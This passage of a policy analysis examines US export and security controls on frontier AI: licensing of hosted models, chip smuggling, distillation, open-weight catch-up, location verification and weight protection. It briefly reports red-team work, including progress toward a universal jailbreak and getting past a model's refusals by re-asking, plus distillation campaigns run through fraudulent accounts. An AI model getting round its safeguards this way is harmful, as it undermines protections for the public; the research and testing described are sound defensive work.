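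The government might have argued that the model's answers are exports. If Fable writes a working attack for someone in Moscow, useful technical information has left the country, and Just Security's tests suggest that some answers from public models could count as controlled technical data. This is a plausible basis for controlling those answers, but a weak one for requiring a licence for all foreign use, which includes a Danish student asking the model to correct her English.

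Commerce also applied a country-specific rule worldwide, which Mayer Brown says had no precedent. One practical reason to do so is that a provider that cannot identify Russian intelligence officers can be sure of excluding them only by excluding everyone. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service with a military use. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish technical thresholds under 0Y521, a holding category in its control list. Developers would then know in advance which models worried the government.

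### A lawsuit without a ruling and a bill without a Senate vote

Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek to block enforcement in the meantime. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not recover the competitive position it was losing. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

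Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court decided whether the order was legal. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic never challenged the order in court, and HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating may get other companies a faster result than suing would. This is sensible advice for a company losing sales every day. But because each company has good reason to settle, the government can use a doubtful power repeatedly without a judge ever examining it.

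Congress could give Commerce clearer authority. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives had already passed in January, would let Commerce regulate "remote access" in addition to exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

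The definition does not require anyone to cross a border, so it would seem to cover a Canadian engineer using a server in Virginia whether the engineer is in San Jose or Toronto. Providers would therefore still have to check nationality. The definition would remove most of the doubt about whether Commerce can regulate remote use. A court might still have to decide whether a hosted model is an item under US export law, though the government could argue that the weights on the server are one.

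Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. There is no sign of a Senate vote since. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

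BIS has meanwhile restricted some remote use without the bill. Its November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies controls the chips inside them, as Morrison Foerster explains. Chips sent abroad are undoubtedly exports, so BIS did not have to claim that renting out computing power is also an export. The rule does not require a licence for foreigners to query a hosted American model. As of December 2026, they can use Fable without one, but Commerce could presumably send Anthropic or another developer a new letter.

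### The unpublished review framework

The administration had meanwhile been working on the review process in Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government then choose together. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government for the top tier of Mythos access look similar, although the company has not said they are part of this process.

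The order says that its section on these reviews does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but another section preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the reviews are. A developer can decline to take part, but it now knows that the government may block a release at 90 minutes' notice. Taking part does not rule that out, since Anthropic had shown the government Fable 5 before releasing it.

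In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary process may miss dangerous models. Major developers could refuse to join, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the reviews could be too short to find the risks. The service also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

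The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document or its testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its publication. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and no public version is known as of December.

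There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret. If the NSA published its cyber tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. But these reasons do not apply to the timetable, the kinds of model covered or how a developer can contest a decision. Start-ups need this information to plan releases, and foreign customers need it to judge how long they may have to wait.

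*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the guidelines exempt open-weight models made by US companies. The administration may have judged these models too weak to matter, or wanted to help them compete with Chinese ones. Either reason may hold for now, but the exemption would become dangerous if an American company built an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. Reviewing such a model before release would be far more valuable than reviewing a hosted one, because the government could not have it switched off afterwards the way it did with Fable in June.

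By October the administration was relying less on voluntary measures. On 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

### The dispute over British testing

The order lets the US government see new models before "other trusted partners", but does not specify whether those partners can include allied governments. At some point the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The institute had tested Fable 5 before its release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this decision. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report.

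The administration has not publicly explained its request. It may have worried about leaks, since every additional tester gets access to abilities that the developer has not yet decided how to restrict. It may also have wanted to finish its own review first, but a short delay would have allowed that and still let the British institute test each model before its public release.

The request also had drawbacks for the United States. The institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 showed that it is good at finding weaknesses. If a developer cannot share a model with the institute before release, it is more likely to learn about such a weakness after hundreds of millions of people have access, when fixing it may require another shutdown.

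According to the Telegraph, developers can now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. This restores their freedom to share models but does not give the institute a right to see them. The unpublished framework could still restrict such sharing, and Conner considered that an open question two days after the report.

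## How chips and capabilities spread beyond the intended partners

A government that chooses its partners controls only where chips and models go first. Partners can resell chips or rent them out, thieves can copy model weights, and paying customers can train rival models on a model's outputs. Other developers can also build equally capable models and release them for free, whoever the partners are.

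### Diverted chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2023 that Chinese buyers could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Ideally, CNAS thought, the number would stay in the tens or hundreds, far below what a single AI lab needs. The forecast was probably too low. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

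The most detailed recent estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, is 90 percent confident that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 13 times the three-year quota that the diffusion rule would have given a middle-tier country.

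Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first is based on chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and investigative journalism, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, then reduced that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the volume each one handles. The first estimate had a median of 530,000 and the second had a median of 700,000.

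The two figures are close, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The detection rate is also little better than a guess. Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

Two cases make up about 90 percent of the documented total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treated the cases as separate, but a US indictment of 8 December 2026 links them. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that a Chinese businessman used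 his companies to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, including some with military ties. Epoch may therefore have counted some chips twice. Without Megaspeed, the total would still be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, though no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations.

Choosing partners carefully can do a lot to prevent diversion, because large shipments pass through companies that someone can inspect. A list of approved countries is less useful. Southeast Asian transit points appear in the five US prosecutions covered by EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), which helps explain why BIS singled out four countries in that region in November. But leaks can also start in the United States, where a list of foreign partners would not cover the first sale. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In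 Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner in California. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

Tighter restrictions also make smuggling more profitable. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. Epoch cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into the country over the next three months. A government can reduce smuggling by allowing more legal sales, but those sales also supply its rival with chips.

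### Computing power rented from abroad

A rival company can use chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country. It can send its data to a data centre there, train a model and download the finished weights, while the chips stay where the supplier approved them.

Epoch's estimate leaves out rented chips, so Chinese developers have more computing power than the chips inside China provide. Rentals are harder to estimate than smuggling because a legal rental does not lead to an indictment.

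The November rule's limit on unlicensed supply to Chinese companies, about 760 H100s per data centre, still allows a fair amount of training. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai used 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train GLM-4.7, an open-weight model released in December 2025. Running at 40 percent of their advertised 16-bit speed, 760 H100s could do this in about 170 days. A developer would need more time for experiments and failed runs, and the best models would have improved by then. The limit therefore hinders training a frontier model much more than training a good one.

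The choice of partner matters a great deal because the data centre's operator keeps the chips, deals with the customer directly and can end the contract. This control works only if the operator knows who the customer really is, and ending the contract does not recover a model the customer has already downloaded.

### Stolen weights and the number of partners

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model without paying to train it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. There is much less public evidence about stolen weights than about chips. A victim may not notice that someone has copied a file, and a company that does notice may keep quiet, so the small number of known thefts is only weak evidence that weights are safe.

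A simple calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of partners. If each of n partners leaks with probability q, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose 20 partners each hold a copy of the weights, and each has a 2 percent chance that its copy leaks during the agreement. The chance that all 20 copies stay safe is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 33 percent. With ten partners it is 18 percent, and with 50 it is 64 percent.

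In practice the leaks are unlikely to be independent. Partners may use the same security software or the same contractor, so one flaw could expose several. If all 20 partners could only fail together, the chance of a leak would be just 2 percent, but a leak would expose every copy at once. Thieves also look for the weakest target, so better security at one partner may send them to another. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* finds a related problem with chips, concluding that evasion is probably more common than people suspect because they underestimate how much the risk grows when smugglers combine several tactics.

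Partners also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 19 of the 20 each have a 2 percent chance of a leak and the last has a 30 percent chance. The chance of at least one leak rises to 52 percent. Dropping ten of the careful partners would reduce it to 42 percent, while dropping only the careless one would reduce it to 32 percent. A supplier should therefore worry more about its least careful partner than about how many partners it has.

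The formula for the chance of any loss suits model weights better than chips, because one stolen copy is enough to lose control of a model. A partner that loses 50 chips has done little damage, so the expected number lost is a more useful measure for chips.

### Distillation

A customer who distils a model gets some of its skills but not its weights. The most detailed public report of this is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly wanted examples of reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

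Anthropic traced the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

This is good evidence of organised collection, but it does not show how much the collected answers improved the Chinese models. Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and that this strengthens the case for export controls. Anthropic competes with all three companies and has long supported such controls. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, although a small set of well-chosen examples can still be valuable. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains Z.ai's success more simply, by saying that the company is very good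 at building models. Z.ai was not among the three developers Anthropic accused.

Sorting countries into tiers does little to stop distillation. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the developers distilling it got access through resellers. Vetting individual customers works better, but it is far easier to do for a few hundred organisations than for the general public.

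### Open-weight releases and the gap behind the frontier

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get the whole model, so another country's choice of partners doesn't limit who has it. A government can only restrict releases by developers within its reach, and the US review framework reportedly exempts releases by American developers.

The gap between open-weight and closed models therefore limits how long withholding can work. Researchers usually measure this gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and averages the gap over time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. Its estimate is four months, but would be six if it required a higher score instead.

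CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, across five fields and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. On DeepSeek's own choice of tests, the gap was about two months. DeepSeek nearly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics tests, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the outcome, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Epoch also thinks open-weight models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

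Later in the year, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. It found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to ten months through most of 2025, and by less in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a separate measurement of cyber skills from October. The newest comparison is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a general index and measures the gap from the day a developer published the weights.

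| Measured by | Open-weight model | Type of ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
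| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 2 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 6 |

Most of these results fall between four and eight months. The two-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a sign that the gap is closing, but it comes from one model on one index, on the day its weights came out. By 3 December the same model was three months behind. All the figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the real gap may be larger.

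Amazon's Ergo matches Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in November. Even if the June order on Fable 5 had stayed in force, it would have kept that level of general ability from foreigners for less than five months. The order might have delayed the spread of hacking skills for longer, but the index does not measure those skills separately.

A gap of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. In July, UK AISI and CAISI asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, did so in none. It was still dangerous to weak targets. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on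 a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. One plausible reason is that American providers block most requests for help with cyberattacks, so a company collecting their models' answers for training gets plenty of ordinary code but few exploits. If so, safeguards on hosted models slow the spread of dangerous skills even when general ability spreads.

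Once a model is public, its built-in safeguards do little to prevent misuse. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far.

### Independent development as costs fall

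Even if nobody stole, copied or published a model, other developers would eventually be able to afford to train one like it. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

performance = A(H(spending))

H is the number of computing operations a dollar buys, and it rises as chips get cheaper. A is how much performance those operations produce, and it rises as researchers find better training methods. As a result, each year the same money buys a better model and the same performance costs less.

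The falling cost of a given model creates an "access effect", because more developers can afford it. But the leading developers benefit from the same improvements, and their budgets now buy better models than before (a "performance effect"). Suppose one company spends $100 million on training, another spends $10 million and a hobbyist spends $10,000. The first company is the first to build a model that can find serious software flaws. A few years later the second can do it too, and eventually so can the hobbyist. By then the first company has a much better model, so a capability can spread widely while the leader stays ahead.

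The leaders have also increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret, which widens their advantage. The advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them little. The basic model also assumes that developers can use only models they train themselves, but open-weight releases and distillation let them draw on models trained by others.

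Recent history broadly fits the argument. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Chinese developers kept gaining abilities that only American companies once had, but American companies continued to advance.

The time it takes for a fixed capability to become affordable follows from the rate at which its cost falls. If a capability costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, it costs C/f^t after t years. An actor with a budget of B can afford it when the two are equal, which happens after:

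t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

The table gives the wait, in years, for an illustrative model that costs $100 million to train today.

| Budget | f = 3.5 | f = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| $1 million | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| $100,000 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The lower value of f fits the older evidence in Pilz and colleagues. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. Matching OpenAI's GPT-3 reportedly cost a tenth as much after two years, a factor of about 3.2 a year.

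The higher value comes from two newer models in Epoch's data. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Ten months later, GLM-4.7 scored slightly higher with 7.5 times fewer operations. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 11.5 a year, not counting cheaper chips.

Other pairs imply very different rates. DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 after 21 months with about 6.4 times fewer operations, which implies a factor of only 2.8 a year. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the operations. At that rate, the operations needed would fall several thousandfold a year, which is not believable. More likely, DeepSeek was already training more efficiently than Anthropic, or R1's test score overstated its ability. Distillation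 would also distort the comparison, because the student's operation count leaves out the computation the teacher's developer used. A factor between 3 and 12 a year is a reasonable working range, but the data do not establish a precise figure.

Even at the faster rate, someone with $1 million would wait almost two years before they could afford to train the model in the example. Open-weight models usually catch up in less than eight months. Criminals with small budgets will therefore normally get a capability from a model that a rich developer publishes, long before they could afford to train one themselves. If nobody publishes such a model, the longest they would have to wait depends on how fast training costs fall. Partner choice affects that limit only indirectly, by making it harder for a rival to get enough chips.

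### When a lead gives defenders enough time

A lead is long enough if defenders can install their fixes before attackers have a similar model. This is easiest with software that one company controls and can update everywhere within days. A power company may need more than six months just to schedule the shutdowns required to update its equipment.

A security fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October, Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to the browser's users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Because it did not have to find the flaws first, defenders could have closed this gap by sending users the update sooner, but not by using a better model.

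Open-weight models also help defenders, though people disagree about how much. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can. Delangue's argument is stronger for companies like his, whose engineers can run and adapt the model, than for a hospital with a small IT department.

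A lead in AI may never be enough to protect against some dangers. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Defenders would have to develop, test and manufacture the cure, while the attacker needs only one agent that works. Slowing the spread of AI capabilities by a few months would still delay an attack and give governments time to restrict laboratory supplies, but it would not make the agent harmless once someone could produce it.

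## Security conditions attached to access

Suppliers try to prevent some of these leaks by attaching conditions to what they share. Each condition requires the partner to spend money or time or give up some privacy, and it achieves little unless somebody checks compliance. In the United States, much of this checking falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They favour checks that exporters or independent auditors could carry out, although BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

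### Vetting buyers and approving data centres

Before selling advanced chips, an exporter has to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it plans to use the chips for. This makes it harder for smugglers to order through shell companies. An honest buyer has to reveal its owners and some of its plans, but faces few other burdens. The exporter checks only once, so the check cannot show where the chips go after the sale.

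Vetting also gets weaker as chips change hands. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply a much larger number of small resellers. Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller means to divert the chips. To stop companies from staying ignorant on purpose, BIS tells them in its guidance to ask about suspicious orders and not to have sales staff discourage customers from discussing their plans.

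For large buyers, BIS created a stricter approval in 2024, the data-centre version of validated end user status. In return for licence-free shipments, an approved company has to keep an inventory of its chips and report to BIS twice a year. The diffusion rule added detailed security standards, which the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised under several headings:

- who owns the company
- protection of chips and data to FedRAMP High, a US standard for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified government data
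- extra cybersecurity for AI systems
- the suppliers of the data centre's equipment
- the people who work there.

These standards address theft as well as smuggling, since an intruder or a bribed technician could copy a model without moving a chip. They are also expensive. BIS gave companies a year to meet three of the security requirements, compared with 120 days for the rest of the rule. The owner of the chips had to apply, but other companies might own the building, guard it or manage the software, and BIS could ask each of them for written assurances. The owner could therefore lose its approval because of a weak subcontractor.

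The main flaw in this system is that the company writes its own reports. Outside audits help, but an audit shows only what a data centre looked like on one day. The standards also lost most of their force when BIS abandoned the diffusion rule, so a partner's obligations now depend more on its own licence or deal.

Approved buyers usually promise not to resell their chips or rent them to forbidden customers. An inspector can detect resale because the chips are missing from the racks, but rented chips stay in place. To check rentals, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. The company would have to open its customer records, which its clients may dislike. The audit could still miss a Chinese developer that rents through a front company in a third country.

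### Inspections and recalled chips

An inspector can visit a data centre, compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the export records, and see whether the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but costly and intrusive, and would reserve them for risky exports.

Visits can fail too. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that before inspectors arrived, the defendants had shipped the real servers to China and filled the site with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking credentials, looking for tampered labels and confirming that the equipment runs. A video tour is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate live video. Auditors can make faking harder by giving unexpected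 instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

Another option is to ask the owner to send back a few randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office, starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A smuggler might be able to fly a chip back from China in that time, so the method relies partly on customs checks and courier records.

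The chance of catching a diversion depends on the size of the sample. If a share m of the chips is missing and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is roughly:

1 − (1 − m)^n

An inspector who checks a sample of 20 chips has an 88 percent chance of detecting that 10 percent of the chips are missing, but only an 18 percent chance if 1 percent are missing. The inspector would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss.

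Recalling 300 chips a year from a data centre with 50,000 would more than double its normal replacement work. Avellar and Grunewald argue that recalls would add little to normal repairs, but in the study they cite, of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year, which would be about 225 chips at a site of that size. Recalls therefore suit spot checks for large losses, while an inspector on site can read 300 serial numbers without removing anything.

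### How location verification works

A supplier can also check a chip's location over the network, by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. The check has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that identifies it.
2. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
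3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because nobody knows the number.
4. The landmark checks the signature and converts the delay into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles, and the supplier compares that area with the chip's registered address.

The maximum distance is:

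d = v × (t − p) / 2

Here t is the total delay, p is the time the chip needs to sign the number, and v is the speed of the signal, about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Singapore in 6 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond for signing, it must be within 500 km of Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds over fibre.

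Each millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 km to the estimate. The method can therefore distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait. It would also be unreliable near Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the technique relatively imprecise. Indirect cable routes and busy equipment make it less precise still by adding delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one remedy, using past measurements from each landmark to work out the most likely location.

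Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers can manipulate the delay. They can easily lengthen it by sending traffic on a detour, but this only makes a chip look farther away. Shortening it is more useful to them. If the supplier assumes the slow connections of the ordinary internet, a smuggler with a fast private line can make a distant chip seem close. The supplier can prevent this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. This makes the circles 50% wider, but no line is fast enough to make a chip outside them appear inside. A smuggler would then have to take over a landmark or extract a chip's key and leave the key in Malaysia.

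The check's greatest weakness is that it works only when a chip is switched on and connected. It would miss servers that smugglers divert on the way to the customer, and a smuggler can evade it by keeping stolen chips from connecting to the landmarks. The supplier therefore has to know which chips should be responding, treat a missing response as a warning, and send someone to investigate.

The check costs the partner almost nothing and reveals little beyond the chip's rough location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with a large chipmaker's profits.

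### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some protection against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House's final version of that bill includes the chip act (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). As of 9 December the bill had not become law, but the House might vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

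*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the act, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be built into the chip or be a periodic audit, so the act does not necessarily require delay-based location checks. Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or owners will have time to hide the evidence. The Supermicro case supports her objection. The act's wording covers chips when someone exports or transfers them, so it would apparently miss chips already installed abroad unless they move.

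The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible, since researchers have already built a basic version of such tracking for the H100.

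Nvidia's opt-in monitoring software is now a free service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, it also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not the H100. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had demonstrated a way to estimate which country a chip is in. Nvidia's announcement of the finished service does not mention this feature. The service is useful to an honest partner that wants to prove where its chips are.

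### What it takes to protect model weights

Location checks do not stop someone from copying a file. The best-known guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels according to which attackers each should usually withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical attacker's resources |
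|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

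A partner that wants to keep weights safe from China or Russia needs at least SL4, and SL5 if either country makes the theft a priority. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would require help from national security agencies.

It is unclear how far anyone has got since then. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced protections against criminals, terrorists and most insiders, but not against states that targeted the company specifically, which comes closest to SL3. No independent public assessment appears to put any developer or host state at SL4 or SL5. Some partner governments run classified networks that may resist foreign spies, but this is weak evidence that a data centre with thousands of AI chips and many outside suppliers would be as secure. Meeting FedRAMP High would not be sufficient proof either, because that standard covers unclassified data.

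A supplier can reasonably ask an ally to match the developer's own security, so that the new copy isn't the easiest one to steal. It can hardly demand SL5 if developers have only reached SL3 themselves.

### Conditions on hosted access and outside testers

With hosted access, the main conditions are that the provider checks who the users are, logs what they ask and keeps the data long enough to investigate abuse, which for Fable 5 means 30 days. These measures address distillation and misuse, but they take away some of the partner's privacy, which matters a great deal if the user is an intelligence agency or a hospital.

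Identity checks fail when someone else uses an approved account. In August 2025 attackers stole a customer service chatbot's digital keys and used them to take large amounts of data from companies that had trusted it. Checking the honest user's identity would not have helped. Logging also fails when distillers spread their questions over thousands of accounts, none of which looks unusual.

That theft is one of the examples in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper on outside testers. The researchers consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix of how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, and a "low" rating means the access contributes little. This table shows part of the matrix.

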